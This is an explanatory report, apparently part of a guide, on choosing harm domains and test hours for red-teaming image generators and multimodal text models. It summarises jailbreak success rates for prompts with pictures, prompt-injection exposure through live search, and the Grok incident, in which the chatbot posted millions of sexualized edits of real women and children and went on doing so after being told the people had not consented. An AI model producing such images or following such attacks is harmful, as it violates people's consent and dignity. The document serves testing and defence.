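The questions also can't replace the April test, because a grader can't tell from a correct answer about a laboratory procedure whether the model can draw the equipment clearly enough for a beginner to set it up. Images 2.5 produces more accurate infographics than its predecessor, which could make it more useful to a novice even if its knowledge of biology hasn't improved. The September result is therefore compatible with the expert's finding in April. Running both tests on each version would show whether knowledge or presentation had changed.

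OpenAI doesn't name the question sets in the September card or give scores or sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the models fell far below the thresholds or just short of them. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a language model for the life sciences, includes biology tests as varied as open-ended questions about protocols, virology questions with several correct choices, and predictions of protein function. A picture can easily hold a few chosen options but has less room for a long protocol, so the choice of tests could have affected the result.

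Some newer tests would not fit into a picture at all. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory ones:

- Bio-Probe asks a model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. An image model could draw that number.
- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to develop and implement new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. The grader measures how accurate the predictions are, so the model has to produce a working method.
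- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. The model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design checks on its initial findings.

An image generator's score on single questions therefore poorly predicts how it would contribute to a longer project. This matters most when another model does the planning. In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, a reasoning model and live web search help prepare the picture, so testing the generator alone would not measure what the combined system can draw.

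### New outputs in Images 2.6

Eight weeks after the card for version 2.5, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can make GIFs (short looping animations). Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report, relays a warning from the new system card that checking each frame separately can miss a violation, because the harm may come from the movement or the order of the frames. For example, one frame could show a politician raising her hand and the next a child falling over, and only when played in sequence would they show her hitting him.

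OpenAI introduced controls specifically for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. In a test with 3,077 hostile prompts, it found no statistically significant overall change from version 2.5. An average can stay stable even when one kind of output has a weakness, so a team should report results for animations separately. It should also repeat the April biology test with animations, which can show hand movements that a diagram can't.

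ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that version 2.6 can also export pictures as SVG files. An SVG file is text that tells a browser which shapes to draw, and it can contain scripts that the browser can run. The export feature isn't evidence that Images 2.6 can write a harmful script, and the risk would be small if a separate program made the file by tracing a finished picture. But a team that left cyber off its list because image models don't output code would need to find out how the export works.

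### Text models that read pictures

A text model that accepts pictures gives a malicious user another way to make a request. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) tested whether prompts with pictures are more likely to produce harmful answers. All three work for Appen, a company that supplies data and human annotation for AI.

Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts in 363 pairs. One prompt in each pair combined text with a picture, and the other made an equivalent request in text alone. The prompts concerned illegal activity (334), unethical activity (256) and disinformation (136). The researchers sent the prompts to four models in May and June 2025 and collected 2,904 responses. Seventeen annotators, who did not know which model had written each response, rated them from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful").

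The researchers later gave the same prompts to a successor of each model, and 12 annotators rated another 2,904 responses. The table shows the attack success rate for each model and type of prompt.

| Developer | First model | With picture | Text only | Successor | With picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
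| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Some of these rates look high partly because of how the researchers counted successful attacks. The first-round figures match the share of individual ratings of 2 or above, so a "mildly harmful" rating counts as a successful attack. If only ratings of 4 and 5 counted, GPT-4o's rate for text-only prompts would fall from 30% to about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's from 14% to about 5%. Pixtral 12B's would still be about 39%.

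In Ford and colleagues' first round, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often overall than prompts with pictures (35% against 31%), although the researchers had expected pictures to make attacks more successful. Only Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to prompts with pictures. By the second round, the difference had almost disappeared for every developer except Mistral.

OpenAI's two models are the clearest example of why testers need both kinds of prompt. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the rate for text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%, while the rate for prompts with pictures more than tripled. A team that repeated only its text tests would have reported a small improvement.

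The cause of the rise is less clear. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which may have contributed because annotators rated refusals as not at all harmful. Better image recognition could also raise the rate by itself, since a model that misreads a picture may look safe only because it misses the request. The two rounds had different numbers of annotators. The follow-up also gives two figures for GPT-4o on text-only prompts, about 4% in one passage and 30% in its results table. The rating counts from the first round support 30%.

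The design probably understates what pictures can add. In 211 of the 363 prompts with pictures, the picture was harmless and the words contained the harmful request, so a model could often recognise the problem from the text. Only 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless words. How the red teamers combined text and picture made no statistically significant difference, but with only 63 prompts of the second kind, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

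A paired test also leaves out requests that have no equivalent in words. A man can photograph a woman on a train and ask a model who she is, but a written description of her could fit thousands of people. A novice can photograph a failed cell culture and ask what went wrong without knowing the terms to describe it. Hong and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about that kind of help, because many participants with AI access never uploaded an image.

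Appen has a commercial interest in finding that models need more human testing, but the first-round result contradicted the researchers' hypothesis, which makes it less likely that they designed the study to get a particular answer. The prompts were all single messages in US English, and every model tested is now at least a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to choosing a current model. The study is still useful for its finding that results for one type of input don't carry over to another, or from one model version to the next.

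### Listing domains by input, output and action

A team should list harm domains according to what a system can take in, put out and do, whatever its developer calls it. Both the image generators and the text models support this rule, and the table applies it to some common abilities.

| The system can | Domains to consider |
|---|---|
| Take in photographs | Forged images of private people, if it can also make pictures; identifying or locating strangers, if it can answer questions |
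| Take in web pages or email | Prompt injection |
| Put out legible text in pictures | Biological and cyber instructions; forged documents |
| Put out animations or linked pictures | Harms that appear only in the sequence; step-by-step procedures |
| Put out code or files that software can run | Cyberattack |
| Run code or use tools | Cyberattack; autonomous action |
| Hold long conversations | Self-harm; emotional dependence; persuasion |

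Applying the rule to Images 2.0 would add prompt injection, a domain that a list for image generators would probably omit. The thinking mode uses live search results, so a hostile web page might influence the picture. OpenAI reports no prompt-injection test in the April card, although it may test the search tool elsewhere.

The rule also applies to features that look minor. Images 2.6 can keep a reference image so the user doesn't have to upload it again. A tester should check that the safeguards run on the saved image each time someone uses it, because a harmful request may follow a harmless first edit.

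A team can leave a domain out, but it should record which missing ability justifies the decision. OpenAI's April argument about cyber risk was incomplete but useful, because OpenAI named the missing ability and anyone could reconsider the exclusion when a new version gained something close to it. If OpenAI had only noted that cyber was "not relevant to image models", the next team would not have known what to check.

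A longer list of domains could leave too little time for each, but a new domain doesn't always need a full campaign. The September question sets are a good model for a first screening because they reuse existing questions and grading criteria. If the scores are low and there are few drawing errors, experts can spend most of their time on other domains. They should still look at some of the diagrams, because the screening doesn't measure how well people can learn from them.

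### What still separates the two lists

Text models and image generators still differ most in dangerous capability. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 text models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Two months later, its image models were below High in both. The GPT-6.2 text models have since reached Critical in cybersecurity. A security researcher will therefore usually learn more from an hour testing a text model that can run code than from an hour testing a model that can only generate images.

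Forged pictures of real people remain a much larger problem for image generators than for text models. A text assistant that reads photographs may help someone find a nurse's workplace, which is a serious privacy risk, but it can't produce a realistic nude of her unless it can also make or edit pictures. Because image generators can draw diagrams of laboratory equipment, an image team should add biology to its tests. It shouldn't put biology ahead of sexual images, since forged nudes are still just as common and harmful.

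Harms that build up over a conversation still belong mainly on the text list, because someone who asks for a poster usually stops once they have it. The two lists now share more domains, but the teams should still spend different amounts of time on them. For example, an image team may need a biologist for a few days with each new version, while a text team may need one for months.

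## How the product changes what should be tested

A slide-making tool and a social network can use the same image generator and still need very different tests. The generator can draw a nude or laboratory equipment equally well in both, but the products have different users, accept different inputs and send their pictures to different places. In the scoring rule for testing hours, a product mainly changes the exposure score, but it can also change severity, since a forged photograph does more damage on a public feed than in a private folder.

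### Users and their ages

A text assistant for schoolchildren needs more testing for self-harm and emotional dependence than one that helps accountants match invoices. If the children can also make pictures, testers should spend more time on sexual images of classmates and pictures that encourage eating disorders. A picture tool for the staff of one company, who log in under their own names, carries much less risk of either. Professional users can also increase the testing a domain needs. A text model for virologists will receive detailed questions about pathogens every day, so its testers need to spend more time on biology and over-refusal than testers of a general chatbot.

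A product may reach people the company didn't intend it for. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested xAI's chatbot Grok through its mobile app, its website and its account on the social network X. Apple's store rated the app for ages 13 and up, and the reviewers criticised Grok's "poor age verification". A team working on an adults-only product should test the age check before rating harms to young users as unlikely.

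Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, found a fault of this kind on X itself. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how, under specific conditions, accounts whose age X had not verified could still access age-restricted pornography. X changed the system after Ofcom raised the problem.

Children can be the subjects of pictures as well as users of the product. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, criticises X's official risk reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and platform access. Keeping children out of a photo editor doesn't protect a child whose picture an adult uploads. A team should therefore score the risk to children who use the product separately from the risk to children who appear in its images, because a good age check lowers only the first.

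### Photographs and public sharing

Photo uploads raise the risk that people will use an image generator to forge sexual images of private people, or a text model to identify strangers. On a social network, if the assistant can work on other people's posts, a team should count those posts as uploads, because a user could have a stranger's photograph altered without first saving a copy.

Public sharing makes harassment and deception more serious risks for both kinds of model. If a text model replies under public posts, thousands of people may read a false accusation that only one person would have seen in a private chat. If an image generator posts its pictures publicly, a woman and her colleagues may see a forged picture of her. Both risks are lower for a private image generator, but its users can still copy the pictures elsewhere.

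OpenAI introduced shared prompts in Images 2.5, along with templates and generation from sketches. A shared prompt lets someone with no skill repeat a request that another person spent hours perfecting. A tester who finds a successful attack on such a product should therefore check whether it works with other photographs and from other accounts, because anyone may be able to use a fault that only an expert could discover.

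### Tools, languages and regions

A text assistant that can open web pages and send email needs more testing for prompt injection and the loss of private data than one without tools, which has little opportunity for autonomous action. Permissions also matter. If the assistant can only draft emails, the user has a chance to notice a problem before sending them. For image generators, web access mainly raises the risk of deceptive pictures of current events, because the system can look up what a flooded street looked like that morning.

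Each language added to a product raises the testing priority of every domain where the team has tested safeguards only in English. A text model might refuse a request for help with fraud in English and answer the same request in Tagalog. An image generator's safeguards have to cover both the request and any lettering in the image, so a check that detects extremist slogans in English may miss one in another script.

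Regions differ in what people find harmful. A picture of a woman without her headscarf may not break any rule about nudity, but it could put her in danger from her family. Testers who know the region are best placed to notice this, and Ahmad and colleagues include regional politics and cultural context among the knowledge that outside testers bring. A narrow market can also reduce what needs testing. If a writing and picture tool is sold only to Norwegian town councils, its testers can spend little time on stereotypes about Indian castes.

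Some safeguards apply only in certain countries. Ofcom reports that Grok's developer has stopped people with UK internet addresses from using the standalone service's image tools to view, make or share pornographic content. A tester in California would be using a different version from a tester in Leeds, and neither could check the other's.

### Apps, programming interfaces and downloadable weights

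Many developers offer the same model through a consumer app and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. An API increases the risk of harms that depend on volume. Someone could use a text model to write thousands of different fraud emails, or an image generator to forge pictures of every member of a parliament. An app slows this down because a person usually has to type each request. But a text companion app creates a risk of emotional dependence, which a bare API doesn't create until another company uses it to build a character that lonely users could become attached to.

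Red teamers should choose their access with this in mind. OpenAI has given its testers direct API access, the product intended for release, and special platforms that show several outputs side by side. Ahmad and colleagues explain that an API suits automated testing, while the consumer product comes closest to how people will use the system. A team that tests only one of these may miss problems in the other, such as a fault in the app's upload button or what API customers can do without the app's filters.

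Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further so that it refuses less. The developer can't suspend those users or see what they make. Releasing the weights therefore makes biology and cybersecurity higher priorities for testing a capable text model, and CSAM and forged nudes higher priorities for testing an image generator. It also lowers one privacy risk for both, because users can keep conversations and photographs on their own machines instead of sending them to the developer.

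Testers of downloadable weights should examine the model without any surrounding checks, and again after further training intended to weaken its refusals. They also have to finish before release, because a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded as it can quickly fix an online service.

### Which version to test

Testers can learn what a model can do by trying an early version without safeguards, and what a user could still get from it by trying the finished product. Suppose they ask a finished text assistant for help with a pathogen 300 times and never receive any. The model may be unable to help, or the safeguards may have blocked its help every time. The developer needs to know which is true, because in the second case one fault in the safeguards would give users access to a dangerous capability. Testers can find out by trying the model with the safeguards off.

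Even if the finished product doesn't fail in 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a million people each made one similar request, that would mean up to about 10,000 failures.

OpenAI counted prohibited pictures both before and after Images 2.0's checks, but not every domain needs both measurements. Biology and cybersecurity should be tested early because specialists need time to judge the results and engineers need time to build safeguards. Over-refusal should be tested on the finished product because it can't appear until the model has learned to refuse. Stereotypes should also be tested on the finished product, at least when it rewrites users' requests before they reach the generator, as DALL-E 3's did.

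Early results can end up understating a model's risks, because later training may make it more capable. Ahmad and colleagues also caution that early versions may not give the most representative answers. A team with time for only two rounds could use the first to look for dangerous capabilities and the second to attack the release version, with the settings, filters and account types customers will have.

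### Building on another company's model

Many companies rent a model from a developer and build a product around it. They can reasonably rely on the developer for some of the testing. A small company couldn't repeat months of work with biosecurity experts, and its product probably wouldn't change what the model knows about pathogens. But the developer didn't test the small company's product, so the developer's system card doesn't cover it.

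The company has to test whatever it adds, including its instructions to the model, private data, connected tools and users. A pharmacy chain with a text assistant should check the doses it gives against the chain's own leaflets, how it responds when a customer says she has taken too many tablets, and whether one customer can see another's prescriptions. A dating site that offers photo retouching should test whether a member can use it to undress the person in someone else's profile picture.

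The company should first ask which of the developer's safeguards still work when requests arrive through the API. If one is missing, the developer's published failure rates don't apply. The company should run its own hostile requests through the whole product, record the results, and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model, even if the company's own code hasn't changed.

### Grok's image editing on X

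In December 2025, xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users, according to a Virginia state lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). On X, people could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. In late December, users began asking it to put real women and children in bikinis or sexual positions. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

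*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Exposure therefore rose about fourteenfold, and a testing plan based on mid-December usage would have been out of date by early January.

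The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, and 101 of these as likely to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

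The study defined sexualized images broadly. The definition quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, and also people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Musk's own bikini picture would probably have counted. The labels describe what a picture shows, and a picture can't show whether the person in it agreed, so the study did not establish how many of the estimated 3 million images were made without that person's consent.

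An OpenAI model did most of the labelling. It scored each image for sexual content, realism and the likely presence of a minor, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*. Researchers then checked the images it had flagged as showing a child, to confirm that the person clearly appeared to be under 18. This removed false alarms but would not have found children the model had missed. Even if every label was correct, the sample contained only 101 cases involving children, so sampling error means the total could plausibly lie between about 19,000 and 28,000.

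The New York Times counted only women and reached a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the images in its nine-day period. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images with one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, and people checked a selection. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they include different people and define the content differently. Both indicate that sexualized pictures were a very large part of what the account posted.

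A third group, AI Forensics, examined an earlier sample of images from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that Google's Gemini model recognised public figures in 6%. Gemini may have overlooked some minor celebrities, but a team that tested Grok only with famous people would probably still have missed most of what users later requested.

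All these studies cover publicly visible images, so nobody can infer from them what people made in private. Musk claimed in January that people had made 5.5 billion images in 30 days with Grok's text-to-image feature. If he was right, the 4.6 million images in the nonprofit's study were roughly 0.2% of Grok's output at that pace.

The pictures also show that nudity is an incomplete test for sexual harm. A nudity detector would pass an edited picture of a schoolteacher in a bikini, although she was wearing a coat in the original. When testing an image editor, testers should compare the original photograph with the edited one and record whether the system removed clothing or changed the pose. They should use photographs of consenting adults and stay within the law.

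At this scale, even excellent safeguards would have left a serious problem. If the system had stopped 99% of the requests behind the 1.8 million pictures, about 18,000 would have got through. The real number would probably have been lower, because many people would have given up or never heard of the feature. Even so, a team can't judge whether a product is safe from a low failure rate on 500 test prompts without also estimating how many people will try to misuse it.

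### What is known about testing before the launch

The public evidence on xAI's earlier testing is mostly indirect. When the company released its text model Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had not publicly disclosed any safety testing of the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had promised to be transparent about its risk assessments. Vergnolle cites reporting on internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. None of this shows what xAI tested before it released image editing, five months after Grok 4.

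EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although it was part of the platform. One report rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" because X considered the controls adequate. X and Grok belonged to the same company, so common ownership does not guarantee that anyone will assess a platform and its AI model together.

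Virginia's attorney general goes further and alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most large AI developers use. The state cites Grok's published instructions, which included the phrase "assume good intent". No court has yet heard the companies' defense. If the quotation is accurate, the instruction was at least worth testing, because an assistant that follows it may not check whether a woman agreed to appear in a bikini.

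### Restrictions and investigations

X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users on 8 January. The number of images fell significantly, but anyone who paid could still use the harmful feature. About a week later, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the creation of such pictures in countries where they are illegal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*.

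The rule against bikinis left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 22 January, the Grok app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Ofcom reports that the developer also restricted the standalone service after Ofcom contacted it. A team checking a repair like this has to test the account, the app and the website separately, as both free and paying users, and with requests similar to those the new rule prohibits.

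Reuters reporters ran a more direct test. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and it still produced sexualized images of them, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This avoids the main ambiguity in the large studies, because the reporters stated that there was no consent. The test can't measure how often users make such requests, but a red team could repeat it after every change.

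A product that publishes pictures also needs tests of reporting and removal. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still publicly available on X. Testing only the model would not have revealed this failure, because it happened after the images were generated.

UK law already requires services to update their risk assessments before any significant change, which can include a new feature. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists this duty among the matters Ofcom began investigating on 12 January. Ofcom also planned its own audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

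On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. It has not yet found a breach. Ofcom could not investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the law does not fully cover chatbots. A regulator's investigation can therefore leave out a version of the product that testers should include.

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding its features to the platform (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). That case was still pending in early December. An Amsterdam court has already ordered Grok not to create nude images of people without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day (Sostav, *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия*). The court found that people could get round the filters despite the measures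 the company had announced.

Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer protection laws. Grok's developer responded by condemning non-consensual images and said that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. The company has also sued users it accuses of making such images.

### Snap's test with HackerOne

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, took a more documented approach when it worked with HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with outside security researchers, to test the safeguards on two new AI tools. Before the exercise, Snap chose eight categories of harmful picture, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders, according to CybersecAsia. Eating disorders are a sensible priority for an app popular with teenagers, though a general list could easily omit them.

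Snap turned the categories into "flags", descriptions of specific pictures that would break its policy, and paid researchers who got the system to produce them. This gave researchers a much clearer target than an instruction to find harmful imagery. When several people matched the same flag, Snap paid the reward for the most realistic picture and gave bonuses for other useful results. It also changed the rewards during the exercise to keep researchers interested.

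The 21 testers came from several parts of the world, which helped them recognise harm in different cultures. They didn't need to know how generative AI works. Snap's technical lead for AI safety was surprised that many who knew little about it could get past the filters through creativity and persistence. The organisers admitted only adults, asked candidates how comfortable they were with disturbing material, and blurred harmful pictures until a tester chose to see them.

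Snap's practice of paying testers for listed pictures draws them away from harms that aren't on the list. The account doesn't include a failure rate or compare results before and after the repairs, so it can't show that Snap's tools were safer than Grok. The exercise also covered only pictures made from text. A company with a photo editor could reuse the flags for self-harm and eating disorders, but it would have to add flags for edits to strangers' photographs.

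### Dividing 400 hours between two products

Suppose a company puts one image generator into two products, a public photo editor and an office tool that makes pictures for slides and doesn't accept uploads. The company gives each product 400 hours of testing and scores four domains with the earlier rule, which multiplies exposure, severity and uncertainty. For each domain, only exposure differs between the two products.

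| Harm domain | Severity × uncertainty | Exposure, photo editor | Weight | Hours | Exposure, slide tool | Weight | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | 5 × 2 | 5 | 50 | 200 | 1 | 10 | 83 |
| Fake news pictures | 4 × 2 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1 | 8 | 67 |
| Stereotypes | 2 × 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 5 | 20 | 167 |
| Biology | 5 × 2 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 83 |
| Total | | | 100 | 400 | | 48 | 400 |

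Half of the photo editor's testing hours go to sexual images because anyone can upload a photograph of someone they know. Its users usually supply the people in their pictures, so the generator has fewer opportunities to produce stereotypes. Office workers using the slide tool are more likely to ask for an unnamed "team of engineers" or "nurse with a patient", which leaves those people's appearance up to the generator. Stereotypes therefore take the largest share of the slide tool's testing time.

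Testing time for biology rises from 40 hours to 83 in the slide tool, although its weight is 10 in both products. The increase occurs only because the slide tool's other risks are smaller while the total budget is no smaller. A manager who looked only at the hours might wrongly conclude that slides pose a greater risk of biological misuse than photographs.

The company can avoid this by setting each product's hours in proportion to its total weight. The photo editor has 400 hours for a weight of 100, or four hours per point. At the same rate, the slide tool would get 192 hours: 40 for sexual images, 32 for fake news pictures, 80 for stereotypes and 40 for biology. That would free 208 hours for riskier products. If the company prefers to spend all 800 hours on these two products, each point would get about 5.4 hours, with about 541 hours for the photo editor and 259 for the slide tool. Biology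 would then get 54 hours in each.

Totals are comparable only if both teams use the same scales and divide harms into the same domains. Products with small totals also need a minimum amount of testing time, because setting up accounts, writing tests and checking the results takes time even for a safe product.

Both products use the same generator, so the company may not need to do all the biology testing twice. Specialists could test the generator's capability once, and each product team could then check its own filters. This wouldn't work as well for sexual images, where the danger depends heavily on whether the product accepts photographs.

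The slide tool's testing budget should also change if its features do. Suppose the company lets office workers upload staff photographs and raises the exposure score for sexual images from 1 to 3. The weight for that domain rises from 10 to 30, and the total weight from 48 to 68. At four hours per point, the team needs 272 hours instead of 192. If the budget stayed at 192 hours, the extra time for sexual images would come from the other three domains. Testing for stereotypes would fall from 80 hours to about 56, even though the generator's pictures of nurses had not improved.

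## What the law allows testers to do

A team may be unable to test its image generator for CSAM directly, even if it ranks CSAM above every other harm the system could cause. A red teamer can test whether a system produces fake news pictures by trying to make one. If she did the same with CSAM and succeeded, she might have committed a crime, because UK law prohibits creating or possessing such images even if AI made them, and US law generally does too.

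In its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government acknowledged that criminal liability stopped developers from running these safety tests. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) is slightly more cautious and says companies are either blocked from testing or face significant legal risk. In both cases, developers can't find out when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

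Offenders don't show the same restraint as testers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a webpage that may hold many images. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

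Under the scoring rule, CSAM gets the highest severity score, and its uncertainty score stays high because nobody can run the test that would reduce it. The rule therefore gives the domain many hours that the team can't spend on direct testing.

### Lawful substitutes

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies working against online child sexual exploitation, says in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that teams can instead test content, behaviour and scenarios that are legal but closely related to the crime. Child safety specialists and lawyers help decide which risks the team can test directly and which need a lawful proxy, meaning a legal test that stands in for an illegal one.

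The guide has no worked examples, but OpenAI's test of 4o's classifier for detecting children in uploaded images is similar to what it describes, because a developer can run it with lawful photographs. A team testing a text model could play a child who tells the assistant that an adult has asked her to keep their conversations secret, then check whether the assistant recognises the warning sign and encourages her to tell someone she trusts.

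Choosing a proxy takes expertise because a test can superficially resemble the crime without reflecting what offenders do. The Tech Coalition recommends covering several languages, different kinds of input and multi-step exchanges. Someone who has studied grooming will know which steps matter, while a general security tester may choose the scenario that is easiest to write.

A lawful test can still produce an illegal image by accident. Companies must report such material to NCMEC, the US clearing house, or to the relevant authority elsewhere, so they need a procedure before testing starts. The procedure should name who will stop the session, who will make the report and the few people who may handle the file. US companies have to preserve their reports for a year, so a tester who deletes the image may make matters worse.

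The Tech Coalition has also written a standard template for these reports, so that NCMEC and the police know the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. Without that information, investigators could spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist.

### What a proxy cannot show

If a team sends 1,000 lawful requests from adjacent scenarios and the system handles all of them safely, that is good evidence about requests of that kind but not about requests for CSAM, which the system may handle differently. It may check CSAM requests more strictly, in which case the lawful tests understate its safety. Or its checks may work well on the adjacent scenarios but miss what an offender would ask for.

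Researchers have tried to get around this by inferring what a model can produce from its separate abilities. Thorn, a child protection organisation, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can also produce sexual images of children. Image models can combine ideas they learned separately, which is called compositionality. A developer could therefore assume the danger exists without making an illegal image, and try to remove it by keeping one of the two subjects out of the training data.

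Removing a subject from the training data may not work, however. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, but the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. This test is a good lawful proxy because it checks whether filtering removed the model's ability to draw children in new combinations. It can't show how often a finished product, with its safeguards in place, would produce CSAM.

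Engineers at Thorn, which develops detection tools, rely on partners who are authorised to store and review abuse material. When a model performs badly, the engineers have to wait for those partners' feedback. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if the legal risks were clearer.

A team that has done only proxy testing shouldn't lower its uncertainty score for CSAM as far as it would after a direct test. It can spend the remaining hours on things it can measure lawfully, such as whether the system detects children in uploads, whether it blocks sexual edits to photographs of consenting adults, and how fast the team's reporting procedure is.

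### The UK's offence and its testing defence

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, includes a new offence concerning AI tools and a separate power to protect testers.

The offence covers child sexual abuse (CSA) image generators. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence did not come into force when the Act became law, and the official text still listed it as prospective, meaning not yet in force, in late August 2026.

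According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise a model to produce CSAM, for example by training it on abuse images, and "will not criminalise AI developers". An ordinary image generator should fall outside it, because nobody made or adapted the generator for that purpose.

Some red teaming comes closer to breaking the law, such as training a model with downloadable weights further to weaken its refusals. Testers who trained a copy specifically to find out whether it could learn to produce CSAM would be adapting it for the prohibited use. The law is less clear on general training against refusals, and a team should get legal advice before trying it. The Act includes a defence for preventing or investigating crime, but a tester who relied on it would have to prove it after being charged.

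Sections 111 and 112 contain what the Act calls the technology testing defence. They came into force on 29 June 2026, but they don't protect anyone by themselves. Three things have to happen first:

1. Ministers draft regulations that create the defence.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft, as section 252 of the Act requires.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, with or without conditions.

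Under the bill, an authorised tester could examine whether a tool had been built to make prohibited material, or whether an ordinary tool could be used to make it. The second purpose matters most to mainstream developers. An earlier version of the bill allowed testing only to investigate CSA image generators, and the government widened it in November 2025.

The defence can cover many offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. It can also cover possessing written guidance on sexually abusing children, so the legal problem extends to text models. A tester who got a chatbot to write such guidance could possess an illegal document.

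The government plans to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. It also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. Ministers can charge fees, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking its conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each tester. The government argues that the list of testers may change and that delays could leave gaps in testing. This is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, but it means the public depends on the department's own checks for protection against a badly chosen tester. The defence also applies only to UK offences, so a company that shares test images between London and San Francisco would still have to comply with US law.

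### The case for a US safe harbour

Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can create CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a July 2025 report on the subject, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect testers from prosecution if they meet set conditions. She says red teamers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they imitate accept no such limits.

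Other forms of protection would be easier to introduce but weaker:

| Form of protection | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Protect testers who meet its conditions from federal prosecution | Needs a majority in both houses |
| Public letter or policy from the Justice Department | Tell testers that prosecutors won't charge them | The department can withdraw it |
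| Executive order | Set a policy for the federal government | A later president can revoke it |
| Private agreement with the Justice Department | Protect one company | Each company needs its own |
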